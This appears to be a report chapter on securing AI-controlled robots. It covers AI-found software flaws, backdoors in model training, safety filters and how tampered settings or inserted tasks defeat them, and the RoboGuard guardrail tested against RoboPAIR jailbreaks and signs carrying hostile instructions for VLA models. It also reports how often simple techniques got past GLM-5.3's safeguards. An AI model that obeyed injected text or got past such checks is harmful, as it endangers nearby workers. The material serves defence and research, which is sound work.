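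These tests involved ordinary software rather than robots, but robots often use the same software. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five series of linked attacks that an unreleased model developed, including one that can take over a Linux system without any action by its user. Linux runs on many robots, including the lawnmower in the next study.

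In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) tested three consumer robots: a Hookii lawnmower, a Hypershell powered exoskeleton that helps people walk, and a HOBOT window cleaner. They gave an AI hacking program called CAI only the name of each product. CAI then looked for network and wireless connections, searched for weaknesses and developed attacks where it could. A human operator guided the work and stepped in for safety reasons when tests reached the manufacturers' cloud services.

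| Robot | Flaws reported | Most serious possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lawnmower | 9 | Sending commands to any of 267 connected mowers |
| Exoskeleton | 12 | Sending commands to the motors on a user's body |
| Window cleaner | 17 | Turning off the suction that holds it to the glass |

The 38 flaws took about seven hours to find, compared with an estimated 33 hours for human experts. However, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues state that these times are not controlled measurements. Their best comparison is with an independent human team that examined the exoskeleton in about five hours, with similar results. In the abstract, they write that finding the flaws would previously have taken months, which is hard to reconcile with the estimate of 33 hours.

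Caution is also warranted because the researchers rated the severity of the flaws themselves, had no working attack for two of the exoskeleton flaws and could not reproduce one finding on the window cleaner. Several of them work for Alias Robotics, which develops CAI and a security product for robots and so benefits if readers conclude that robots need better protection from AI.

The study is good evidence that specialists with AI can find many flaws in a robot within a day. It is much weaker evidence for its claim that anyone with AI could do the same, because the work was supervised by specialists, including Olivier Laflamme, who took over the Unitree G1. Many of the flaws were also basic, such as connections that required no login, so a competent person might have found them quickly without AI.

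### Can AI find broken safety rules?

Many automated tools look for software crashes, so they can miss logic bugs, in which a program runs as written but breaks a rule it should follow. For example, a robot's software may accept a dangerous speed limit without ever crashing. The missing ownership check in Unitree's cloud service is another logic bug.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2 December 2026) tested four ways of using AI to find logic bugs. Pogorelec (2026) describes the design in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*. The researchers chose 21 known bugs from four widely used programs and gave the model the unrepaired code. The model had three attempts per bug and could submit up to 1,000 test inputs in each. It received credit if an input produced different results in the repaired and unrepaired versions.

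When the model had to work out the rules from the code, simply asking it to review the code worked best. Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the 21 bugs this way. It found eight by reasoning informally about whether the code was correct, and none with either of the two methods that combined AI with traditional testing tools.

Newer models found many more bugs in the code review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 (released in November 2025) found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 (released in November 2026) found 15.

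A model's training data might have described some of the old bugs, so new discoveries are stronger evidence. In separate tests, the researchers found previously undisclosed bugs in macOS, Linux, the compiler for the Rust programming language and Caliptra, an open design for security chips.

Telling the model which rule the code should follow made a large difference. Mythos 5 then found 20 bugs by reviewing the code and all 21 by reasoning about its correctness. The programs were not robot software, but the result suggests that the warehouse robot's developer could take an exact rule from the threat model, such as that speed near people must never exceed 1.5 m/s, and give it to an AI tool to check the code against. An attacker may have to infer the rule and may not have the source code, so developers have an advantage if they check their code first.

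### Ratings that expire

A feasibility rating based on scarce human expertise lasts only as long as the expertise stays scarce. If AI reduces the time and skill that the five attacks require, their scores might change as follows:

| Threat | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 20, low | 11, high |
| False update | 17, medium | 10, high |
| Misleading sign | 11, high | 7, high |
| Backdoor | 29, very low | 21, low |
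| Jammed Wi-Fi | 8, high | 5, high |

The robot and its software are the same in both columns. For the speed limit, the new score assumes that one proficient person could do in a week what previously took several experts six months. Time therefore falls from 4 points to 0 and expertise from 8 to 3. The points for time are doubtful, but the rating would change from medium to high even without them, because the total for the other four factors falls from 16 to 11.

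A common shortcut would hide part of this change. HEAVENS, an older automotive method, does not score the time an attack takes. Röttgermann and colleagues suggest setting the time score at half the sum of the other four. This estimate is sensible if difficult attacks are always slow. For the speed limit, it would add 5.5 points to the new score and result in a medium threat rating, even though the attack takes only a week.

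AI makes less difference to the window of opportunity and the equipment an attacker needs. Someone who must stand beside the robot with a special tool still has to get into the building. If the scores for these two factors add up to 14 or more, the threat can't be rated above medium, however little skill the attack requires. Limiting physical and network access is therefore likely to protect a device for longer than relying on attackers not understanding how it works.

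Attackers also need access to a capable model. Companies that keep their models on their own servers can monitor users and block hacking requests, but they can't do this with a model that anyone can download. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two recent downloadable models performed about as well at hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

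The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) similarly judged that one of them, GLM-5.2, matched the hacking ability of a closed model released four months earlier.

AISI cautioned that downloadable models might not match the large jump that closed models had made in April 2026. But in September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that the next version, GLM-5.3, could also build complete attacks without help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic, which published the study, competes with the Chinese company that makes GLM-5.3, but the US government centre also assessed the model as highly capable.

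Analysts can use this gap to decide when a rating should expire. If the best closed models can carry out an attack today, downloadable models may be able to do so in four to seven months. A rating that depends on expertise being scarce should therefore expire after about four months, rather than wait for an annual review, and sooner if a much more capable model appears.

A feasibility rating estimates the effort an attack takes, and there is strong evidence that this effort has fallen, so the old rating should be revised. These tests may still exaggerate the danger, because AISI's simulated networks had no staff trying to stop the attack, and none of the tests shows that an AI could take over a particular robot. For these reasons, not every high rating should be treated as a prediction.

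AI also helps the people who repair software. Carlini and colleagues expect it to benefit defenders more than attackers in the long run, after a possibly difficult transition. This will make robots more secure only if their makers act on what researchers find. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried to report the exoskeleton's flaws, Hypershell replied that it was not accepting such reports.

### When to reopen the analysis

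An analyst can prepare for these changes by dating each rating and recording the assumptions behind it. If a rating reads "low, because the attack needs several experts", a colleague can later check whether that is still true. It also helps to score each threat a second time as if attackers had unlimited expertise and time. If a threat with a severe impact becomes highly feasible in the second score, the institution should treat it now rather than wait for the first rating to become outdated. Developers can also run AI tools on their own products before release and after each major update.

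ISO/SAE 21434 treats this as continuing work. It requires institutions to monitor new security information, decide whether it affects their products and manage vulnerabilities until support ends. For the warehouse robot, any of these events should reopen the analysis:

- Someone publishes an attack on a similar robot or on a component it uses.
- The maker changes the model, a supplier or the way updates reach the robot.
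- A new AI model is clearly better at finding or exploiting flaws.
- The robot has a near miss that nobody can explain.
- The logistics company changes the layout, the loads or how close people work.
- The expiry date of a rating passes.

A change in the robot's loads affects how far an attacker must raise its speed limit to defeat the 2-metre zone, even though the change may look unrelated to cybersecurity. If heavier cartons reduce the robot's deceleration from 1.5 to 0.8 m/s², it needs about 1.7 metres to stop from 1.5 m/s. It still stops within the zone, but an intruder now has to raise the speed limit only to about 1.64 m/s to make it overrun. A technician could easily overlook an increase of less than 10%.

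## What must developers build in?

Buyers can't fix most of the weaknesses that researchers have found in robots. If the maker has built the same password into every machine, or left the login out of the control app, a warehouse company has to accept that choice or buy a different robot. Most of the technical protection must therefore come from the developer. Yet Feng and colleagues observe that the industry focuses on precision and cost and often treats security as an afterthought.

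Developers need controls that keep hostile actors out of the device and controls that limit the harm it can do once its AI model has gone wrong. For AI-controlled devices, limiting harm deserves more effort, because a model that receives every message through a secure channel can still follow instructions on a sign that a stranger taped to a shelf.

### Controlling who gives the orders

Each device needs its own secret key, ideally stored in a chip that never releases it, to prove its identity to the fleet service. Someone who takes one robot apart can then access only that robot. Yarbo's garden robots lacked this protection because they all shared an administrator password.

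Each of Shark's vacuums had its own key, but the fleet service let one vacuum's certificate command others. The missing control was least privilege, which means giving every person, device and program only the powers its job requires. The warehouse robot's key should let it fetch its own jobs and report its own status. A technician's account should give access to one robot for the length of a repair, and no account in the fleet service should be able to change the safety controller's settings.

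Some accounts still need wide powers, such as the one that releases updates to the whole fleet. The developer can require two people to approve each release, and can limit it to ten robots out of a thousand on the first day. A gradual release limits the damage from an update that causes problems immediately, but it does little against a backdoor that stays inactive until triggered.

The robot must also authenticate every command. The check value on each message should depend on a secret key, so that a stranger can't produce a matching one. Each message should also carry a running number, so that an attacker can't replay a recorded order to move while someone is standing in front of the robot. Strangers could steer Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 without logging in, which command authentication would have prevented.

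Authentication can't guarantee that messages arrive, so the robot needs a safe state to enter when an attacker jams the radio link. Authentication also doesn't help when a genuine sender gives a harmful order. If the VLA model on the warehouse's server misreads a sign, its movement commands still reach the robot with a correct check value and sequence number.

### Checking what the device runs and senses

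Digital signatures protect firmware and model files. The developer signs each file with a private key, and the device holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. The device refuses any file that fails the check. It should also refuse old versions with known flaws, since their signatures are still valid. Signatures need to cover model weights and stored settings as well as firmware, because an attacker who replaces the weights can change the device's behaviour without altering its program.

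Signing each update digitally stops an outsider from sending the robots a false one. But a signature shows only that a file was signed with the developer's private key, so an attacker who steals the key can sign anything. Developers should keep that key on dedicated hardware that ordinary office computers can't reach. If a supplier's employee planted a backdoor during training, the developer will unknowingly sign it along with the rest of the model.

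To make that less likely, the developer can record where each batch of training data came from and who changed it, then look for unusual combinations of words, objects and movements. Liu and colleagues warn that a tampered model that generates artificial training examples may pass its backdoor to models that were never trained on the original poisoned data.

Trying random words would probably have exposed the Binghamton backdoors, but it works much less well when the trigger combines an object with a phrase, because a thousand objects and a thousand phrases make a million pairs. Data checks therefore reduce the chance of a backdoor, but a developer still can't assume afterward that the model has none.

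Similar reasoning applies to what the device senses. A printed patch that hides a pallet from the camera may not affect the laser scanner, and a false satellite position won't match the distance the wheels have covered. When two sensors disagree about the distance to an obstacle, the simplest cautious rule is to use the shorter reading. An attacker then has to deceive both sensors to cause a collision, but can still stop the robot by deceiving one. Comparing sensors also gives weaker protection if both feed the same AI model. Li and colleagues list the fragility of systems that combine several kinds of sensor among the field's overlooked problems.

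### Keeping records and repairing flaws

A tamper-evident log helps investigators distinguish an attack from a breakdown. Each entry contains a short value calculated from the previous entry, so if someone deletes or alters an entry, the values no longer match. An intruder with full control of the robot could recalculate all the values, so the robot should regularly send the latest one to another computer. The log should record each command and its source, the model's version, and each time a safety mechanism overrode the model. The log won't prevent an attack, and intruders can add false entries once they break in.

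A developer that keeps a list of every program, library, model and dataset in each product can quickly find out which robots contain a newly reported flaw, such as one in a common Linux component. The list doesn't help against flaws that nobody has found, and someone still has to make the repair.

Outsiders often find security flaws before the developer does, so they need an address for reports, staff who answer, and a promise that the company won't take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. Hypershell turned away reports about its exoskeleton and gave up a free source of warnings. A reporting channel doesn't help against attackers who don't disclose the flaws they find.

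The developer should provide updates for as long as people use the device, regardless of the legal minimum, because an old robot arm can injure someone as badly as a new one. Even prompt updates leave a device vulnerable between the discovery of a flaw and its repair, and some owners will never install them. If a developer can no longer support a device, it should at least let the owner turn off the network functions and keep using the rest.

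### Putting the safety controller out of reach

None of these controls would stop a VLA model that has misread a sign, or a backdoor in a correctly signed file. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers must therefore enforce safety outside the model. Training can improve a model's usual behaviour, but training alone can't block a bad decision before it reaches the motors. The paper calls for a barrier that the model can't bypass and that engineers can test and update separately.

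The position paper offers no experimental evidence, but its argument is convincing because engineers can check a small, fixed program much more thoroughly than a model with billions of learned numbers.

The warehouse robot's safety controller, which can overrule the VLA model, is a simple barrier of this kind. To withstand an attacker, it needs its own processor and a direct way to cut power to the motors. Its settings should be impossible to change over a network, so a technician might have to turn a key on the robot itself to change them. The developer can also fix a safe maximum speed in the hardware, so that a technician can set the limit below that speed but not above it.

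This separation could do more for safety than better components. In the invented warehouse example, if the key switch cuts an intruder's chance of reaching the safety controller from one in four to one in a hundred, accidents from attacks fall from 0.0025 to 0.0001 a year. Total accidents then fall from 0.0026 to 0.0002 a year, a cut of more than 90%. More reliable components would cut the total by less than 4%.

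However, the controller can only slow or stop the robot. It can't choose a better movement, and its scanner covers only the area near the floor.

### How a runtime safety filter works

A runtime safety filter checks each command and changes it only as much as safety requires. For example, if the model outputs a full-speed command, the filter can lower the speed instead of stopping the robot.

Many filters use a control barrier function, written *h*(*x*), where *x* is the device's state, such as its position and speed. The function measures how much safety margin remains. The device is safe as long as

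*h*(*x*) ≥ 0

and the filter maintains this by allowing only commands that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

Here d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which the margin changes, and *α* is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The margin may shrink at a rate of at most *α* times its current value. In the worst permitted case, the margin after time *t* is its starting value multiplied by *e*^(−*αt*), which shrinks but never reaches zero. A device that starts in a safe state therefore stays in one. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the standard form of the filter, which selects the permitted command closest to the one the main controller requested.

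Suppose the warehouse robot is driving straight towards a stationary worker at distance *d*, and the robot must keep at least *d*_min away. The simplest margin is *h* = *d* − *d*_min. It shrinks at the robot's speed *v*, so the condition becomes *v* ≤ *α*(*d* − *d*_min). If *α* is 1 per second, the robot may travel at up to 1 m/s with 1 metre to spare, and up to 0.5 m/s with half a metre.

This version works if the robot can change speed instantly, but a heavy robot can't. Its filter has to control acceleration or braking instead, and neither appears in the rate of change of *d* − *d*_min. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that a filter can't enforce the barrier condition when the command has no direct effect on that condition.

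The solution is to include the braking distance, *v*²/(2*a*) for a deceleration *a*, which must not exceed the distance to spare. Rearranging gives a simple speed rule:

*v* ≤ √(2*a*(*d* − *d*_min))

If the robot can decelerate at 1.5 m/s² and has 1 metre in which to stop, it may travel at up to about 1.73 m/s. If it takes 0.2 seconds to react, the limit falls to about 1.46 m/s. The margin must also be larger for workers walking towards the robot.

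The speed rule can also serve as a barrier function, with *h* = *d* − *d*_min − *v*²/(2*a*). When *h* reaches zero, the barrier condition requires the moving robot to brake at its full deceleration.

### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee holds only if the filter is running, its stored values are correct and its sensors are accurate. If an attacker controls any of these, the guarantee no longer protects the worker. The table applies the speed rule to a worker standing 2 metres away, with a minimum gap of 1 metre and no reaction time. The robot's real deceleration is always 1.5 m/s².

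| What the attacker changes | Speed allowed | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.73 m/s | 1 m | Robot stops 1 m from the worker |
| Stored deceleration, from 1.5 to 6 m/s² | 3.46 m/s | 4 m | Robot hits the worker |
| Stored minimum gap, from 1 m to 0 | 2.45 m/s | 2 m | Robot stops only when it reaches the worker |
| Distance reading, from 2 m to 5 m | 3.46 m/s | 4 m | Robot hits the worker |
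| Filter switched off, and model orders 3 m/s | No limit | 3 m | Robot hits the worker |

In the middle three cases, the filter calculates the speed correctly from false information, so an engineer who tested only its program would find no fault.

Developers also need to protect the value of *α*. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a similar setting that determines whether a filter intervenes early or only at the last moment. In the simplest warehouse version, raising *α* from 1 to 5 would let the robot travel at 5 m/s with 1 metre to spare, although it would need more than 8 metres to stop. Developers should sign these values, set limits on them in hardware and run the filter on a separate computer from the AI model.

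False sensor readings are harder to deal with. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) notes that most work on safety filters assumes perfect information about the device's state. Its filter is designed for cases where an attacker may have changed every pixel of a camera image by up to a set amount. The filter calculates all the positions the device could be in and allows a command only if it would be safe in every one. In a simulation, manipulated images steered an aircraft off a runway as it taxied at 5 m/s, but the aircraft stayed on the runway when the filter was used.

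The method is far from ready for a warehouse robot. The images were only 8 by 16 pixels, and the filter controlled only the aircraft's steering. The preparatory calculations also grow exponentially with the number of values needed to describe the device. Because the guarantee covers only small changes to each pixel, it wouldn't apply to a printed patch that completely covers part of the scene. For now, a separate laser scanner is the more practical protection.

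Filters can also respond very differently to the same bad data. In *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, Ghosh, Sow and Zhang (2026) added noise to a simulated humanoid's distance readings. With one filter, the robot collided far more often even when there was fairly little noise, while two other filters remained relatively stable. Crowded surroundings caused collisions even without tampering. With a barrier-function filter, the robot had no collisions among five obstacles, but among 30 it was in collision for 106 simulation steps. These results are preliminary and come from one simulated setup, so they support testing filters under bad conditions more than they support choosing a particular filter.

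### Filters on arms and humanoids

A few numbers can describe a wheeled robot approaching a wall, but an arm or a humanoid changes shape as it moves, which makes its filter much harder to set correctly. *Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can defeat a humanoid's filter without tampering with its program, settings or sensors.

The attacker in the study is an ordinary user who gives the robot an extra task between two others. Each task is safe by itself, but the extra one can leave the robot's arm in a position from which the filter can't prevent a collision during the next task.

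The weakness comes from a setting that determines how quickly the filter must move the robot away from an obstacle once the robot gets too close. If the setting is too low, a fast-moving arm hits the obstacle before it can turn back. If it is too high, the filter commands a movement that the joints can't produce. In one case Bao and colleagues examined, raising the setting stopped the attack at first, but raising it further made the attack work again.

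The researchers found at least one successful attack on each of the seven filters they tested in simulation. They then reproduced one attack per filter on a real Unitree G1, using its upper body and a stationary obstacle. The attacker would need to know the filter's settings, the robot's next task and the positions of obstacles, but could learn the settings by buying the same model.

Bao and colleagues placed obstacles where they expected the filters to fail, and they acknowledge they can't say how common such situations are. Their results prove that the attack is possible but don't show that most humanoids are in danger from it. A developer can make the attack harder by not letting users insert tasks into a schedule the robot has already started. This makes the robot less flexible, but that is a reasonable trade-off for a machine that works near people.

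Filters for VLA models don't yet prevent every collision, even when nobody is attacking. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) built barrier conditions into how the model generates movements. The robot avoided collisions in 82.81% of simulated trials, so it collided in about one in six.

*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) reports that a filter that continually updated the positions of moving obstacles reduced collisions by more than 43% on average, compared with a method that analysed the scene only once. Such filters are useful, but they do not replace a separate safety controller.

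### A guardrail for plans

Kim and colleagues point out that a filter for physical movements can't recognise when handing someone a knife would be dangerous. A language model might, but it would be too slow to prevent a collision. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) therefore describes a design in which a fast filter checks movements and a slower language model checks whether the plan breaks any safety rules.

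RoboGuard does the slower job. It is the subject of Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, and it works in three steps:

1. The developer writes general rules. In the experiment, these were to respect privacy, not to harm anyone physically and to avoid potentially hazardous areas.
2. A separate language model applies the rules to the robot's current map and turns them into exact restrictions, such as "never go to region 3". It doesn't see the user's request, so a hostile prompt can't influence it directly.
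3. A conventional program compares the robot's plan with these restrictions. If the plan breaks one, the program replaces it with a plan that follows them all.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard with a planner that ran on GPT-4o. They chose seven harmful behaviours, including blocking an emergency exit, knocking a shelf onto a bystander and driving into a person. They worded each behaviour ten ways and tested every wording in three simulated environments, which made 210 trials per attack. The strongest attacks used the jailbreaking program RoboPAIR. Some versions were adaptive, meaning they adjusted their prompts to RoboGuard.

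| Attack | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Ready-made template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, not adaptive | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Adaptive, sees only RoboGuard's inputs and outputs | Not tested | 2.5% |
| Adaptive, also sees the robot's map | Not tested | 2.9% |
| Adaptive, also sees RoboGuard's restrictions | Not tested | 3.8% |
| Adaptive, sees both the map and the restrictions | Not tested | 5.2% |

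This is a large improvement, and the defence remained fairly effective when the attacker knew how it worked. But the abstract's claim that RoboGuard reduces unsafe plans to below 3% doesn't cover the two best-informed attackers. A developer should plan for the 5.2% figure, since an attacker can often buy the same robot and study it.

Even a 5.2% success rate is too high if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5.2% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 13 attempts. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. RoboGuard fails when the language model misses a restriction, for example by not treating a hammer as a possible weapon, and an attacker who finds such a gap might be able to use it repeatedly. The robot should therefore lock out a user after several refusals and alert staff.

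Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the conventional program always enforces the restrictions it receives, but they can't prove that the restrictions are the right ones. Whether they are depends heavily on how well the language model reasons. When the researchers stopped it from reasoning step by step, the attack success rate in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. GPT-4o is now an old model, so a newer one might write better restrictions, but attackers can use newer models too.

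RoboGuard allowed all ten safe tasks in the test, which is encouraging, but ten are too few to show how often it would interrupt ordinary work.

The team also tried 35 harmful requests on a real wheeled robot. RoboPAIR succeeded every time without RoboGuard and never with it. With so few trials, the true success rate with RoboGuard could still be as high as about 8%. In one trial, the request was to find a person and drive into them. RoboGuard let the robot explore while the robot's map showed nobody, then blocked the collision once the robot detected someone.

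RoboGuard can therefore adapt to new surroundings, but it can't protect a person who is missing from the map. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly corrupted map would defeat it. Like PROTEA, RoboGuard needs a readable plan. In the warehouse, it could complement the safety controller and the runtime filter but not replace them.

### Cryptography that can be replaced

Device keys, authenticated commands and signed updates all depend on cryptography. A robot sold today might still be working in 15 years, and cryptography that is secure now may not stay secure that long. On 2 December 2026, US cybersecurity officials warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

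On the same day, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged those who run or supply the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The agency did not identify the weakened systems, according to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and four other technology companies supported a faster transition.

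The NSA's advice doesn't cover warehouse robots, but the next day NIST (2026) told organisations in general to "aggressively accelerate" their planned transitions, starting with high-risk and critical systems. Robots that can injure people should count as high-risk. NIST also said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing recent research by Anthropic.

A developer should make a robot's cryptography replaceable, so that the developer can change it again if someone finds a weakness in the new post-quantum algorithms. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the NSA's advice to adopt these algorithms rapidly because they are all relatively new.

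The greatest danger to a robot is a forged developer signature, which could make every robot in a fleet accept a false update. Developers must replace the signature method before attackers can forge it. The replacement also arrives as a signed update, so after that point robots would have no way to distinguish it from an attacker's update. If the old method is stored in read-only memory, a technician may have to fit a new part to every robot.

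Developers need to design devices from the start to support new signature algorithms and larger signatures. Signatures under ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards, take up at least 2,420 bytes, compared with about 64 for a common type used today. During the transition, a robot can require both an old and a new signature on every update, so that an attacker has to forge both. If it accepted either one, an attacker would need to forge only the weaker.

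The safety controller also needs replaceable cryptography if it accepts signed updates or settings. Developers can easily overlook it because it is a small computer that rarely changes, and it may have little memory to spare. But if they upgrade only the main computer, an attacker who can forge the old signatures could still change the program that stops the robot.

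## What must deployers do that developers cannot?

The same robot may be far safer in one warehouse than in another. One warehouse gives the robot its own network, lets the developer's technicians connect only when a manager agrees, and keeps visitors away from the shelves. Another puts the robot on the office Wi-Fi and leaves a technician's account open all year. The developer has little control over these conditions, because the deployer runs the network, the staff accounts, and the aisles. The deployer also decides whether to use the robot at all.

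*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* gives deployers official advice from nine agencies in seven countries. Two national cybersecurity agencies, CISA in the United States and ASD's ACSC in Australia, led the writing, and the document was published on 3 December 2025. Its four principles are that deployers should understand AI, consider whether and how it suits their operation, govern and test it, and build in human oversight and safe ways to fail. The advice is voluntary and is meant for owners of critical infrastructure, such as water and power plants, but most of it applies equally well to a warehouse.

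### Deciding whether to use AI, and on what terms

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise deployers to check whether an established technology would do the job before they choose a more complex one. In their example, an invented company wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Before choosing AI, it sets targets, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and requires false alarms to be rare.

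In the warehouse, a conventional robot with a fixed program may be enough if every carton is the same size and has a known place on the shelf. Using one removes the risks of misleading signs and planted backdoors in the model, though flaws in passwords and cloud services would remain. A VLA model is easier to justify if the goods vary a lot.

Deployers have the most influence over a vendor before they sign the contract. The agencies suggest terms that cover:

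- which AI features the product contains, and where the models run
- a duty to warn customers if the vendor finds that the AI can give bad advice or act inappropriately
- how the vendor may use the site's operating data
- whether the product can work without a constant internet connection
- the deployer's power to turn AI features off.

The duty to warn is especially useful for a robot with a VLA model, because the vendor might not regard a tendency to obey text on cartons as a software flaw and so might leave it out of its ordinary security notices. Being able to turn off the AI helps little if the robot then blocks an aisle, so the logistics company should also ask for a simple mode that lets staff move the robot to a parking place.

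### Testing the AI and limiting its control

Once the robot arrives, CISA and ASD's ACSC want the deployer to list every AI component and everything that depends on it, and to log the AI's inputs and outputs. The warehouse's list would include the VLA model, its version, the server it runs on and the order software that writes its instructions. The log should record the AI under its own identity, so that investigators can distinguish the model's actions from a technician's.

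The agencies recommend testing first on equipment built for the purpose, then on realistic hardware outside production, and only then on the live system. The logistics company could test each new model on one robot in a closed aisle, using the company's own cartons, labels and lighting, which the developer can't fully reproduce. This could reveal that a new model grips a certain carton badly, but it would probably miss a backdoor with an unusual trigger.

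The guidance also advises deployers to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is in the loop. This advice suits an AI that recommends when to service a generator, since an engineer can take a day to decide. But a person can't approve every batch of a VLA model's movements, since ten robots would require about 20 decisions a second. The logistics company can instead require approval for rarer events, such as installing a new model, introducing a new type of job or restarting a robot after a safety stop.

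Deployers should also decide in advance when to go back to conventional automation. The logistics company might park a robot if its safety controller has to override the model five times in an hour. People would then have to do the picking, but the agencies warn that staff who depend on AI can lose their manual skills. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote with agencies in six other countries, asks whether operators have a "clear and tested procedure for manual intervention". One practice shift without robots could reveal that nobody knows how to print a picking list. Practice also makes it easier to stop the robots during a suspected attack, because the warehouse can stay open without them.

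### Language models and safety decisions

In their guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because these models aren't reliable enough and sometimes invent information. The agencies give no test results, but their view is consistent with the RoboGuard experiments, in which the best-informed attackers sometimes got past that guardrail.

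The warehouse robot follows the most important part of this advice, because a fixed program decides when to stop for a person. A guardrail like RoboGuard fits the advice only as an extra layer. But with a VLA model, safety decisions are hard to separate from other decisions. The model's choice of how to grip a heavy carton above someone's head affects that person's safety, even if nobody has labelled it a safety decision.

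The guidance doesn't directly address robots controlled by VLA models. It describes language models as typical of business systems, with simpler predictive models closer to the machinery. But a VLA model often contains a language model and is only one step from the motors. Deployers of these robots therefore have to extend the advice themselves, and the cautious way is to assume that the model will sometimes choose a dangerous movement.

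AI standards will give deployers limited help, since the agencies say these standards are "broadly aligned" to office IT. A certificate under such a standard may be good evidence that a vendor protects its training data, but it is weak evidence that a robot arm will stop in time. The logistics company should also ask for evidence under machine safety and industrial security standards.

### Dividing the site into zones

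Under the IEC 62443 series on industrial security, deployers should divide a site into zones and control the connections between them. IEC describes a zone as a group of equipment with similar risks. ISA (2020), the US edition of one part of the series, defines a conduit as a group of communication channels that connect zones and share security requirements.

The warehouse could have four zones:

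- the safety controllers
- the robots and the server that runs the VLA model
- the office, including the order software
- a buffer between the site and the internet, which contains the gateway to the fleet service.

The order software may send jobs to the server, but office laptops may not contact the robots. No other zone may change the safety controllers' settings. NCSC points out that on an undivided network, a contractor who connects to repair one machine could reach all the others.

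The standard has four security levels, which rise with the strength of the attacker that a zone must withstand. A zone can have a different level for each of seven requirements: identifying users, limiting what they can do, protecting integrity, keeping data confidential, restricting data flows, responding to events, and staying available. IEC gives the example (3, 3, 3, 1, 2, 1, 3), in the same order, for a zone where confidentiality matters little. The low confidentiality level suits the safety controllers, whose speed limit needs to be correct but not secret. But the logistics company would probably want more than level 1 for responding to events, because somebody should immediately investigate an unexplained change to that limit.

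Deployers can keep using older equipment if other measures compensate for its missing security features. For example, a gateway can require a password before anyone connects to a robot that has no login. Zones are less effective against wireless attacks. NCSC warns that an unsecured radio link may be missing from the network diagram and still give outsiders a way in. A firewall between the office and the robots would not have stopped the Bluetooth attack on the Unitree G1.

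ISA notes that organisations tolerate different levels of risk, and it aims to reduce risk to a tolerable level. If an attack could injure a worker, the stricter safety test still applies.

### Sending data out without letting attackers in

An AI service outside the site often needs operating data, but a permanent connection for collecting it could let an intruder in. CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer designs in which the site sends the data out and the service has no standing access. The strictest version uses a data diode, whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction, so nobody can reverse the flow by changing a setting.

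A diode would work for the operating data that the robot's maker collects, but not for the fleet service, which also has to send jobs and updates back. For two-way traffic, NCSC advises starting every connection from inside the site. This stops strangers from contacting the robots directly, but an intruder who controls the fleet service could still send a false job in its replies.

The logistics company can limit what such a job contains. NCSC recommends checks at the boundary that accept only messages with the expected structure and values. The gateway could require each job to be a shelf number and a product code from a fixed list, so that it could not carry hostile text aimed at the VLA model. An intruder could still use valid codes to send robots to a crowded aisle, so the safety controllers would remain essential.

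### Planning for an intruder who is already inside

Zones don't help much if everything within a zone trusts everything else. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, written with four other US departments and agencies and published on 29 April 2026, assumes that an intruder has already got in. Under zero trust, each user and device must prove its identity, even on the right network, and gets only the access it needs.

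CISA cautions against copying office security methods without adapting them. For example, a routine network scan can knock an old industrial device offline. For equipment with little computing power, CISA prioritizes signing messages over encrypting them, because a forged command is usually more dangerous than one an outsider can read.

For remote repairs, CISA strongly recommends a jump host, a well-protected computer that serves as the only way in. A technician from the robot's maker would log in there with a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The manager would open access to one robot for an hour, and the jump host would record the session. If someone stole the technician's password, it would be of little use outside that hour.

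The guide also says deployers should decide beforehand when to disconnect equipment and who may do so. CISA's examples show why one rule won't fit every case. An intruder on a safety network can justify shutting down the whole operation, while a compromised workstation that is already disconnected may not. In the warehouse, an unexplained change to a safety controller's settings should stop every robot. If an office laptop is infected, it may be enough to cut the link to the order software and let the robots finish their jobs. A night supervisor needs the authority to make either decision without waiting for a director's approval.

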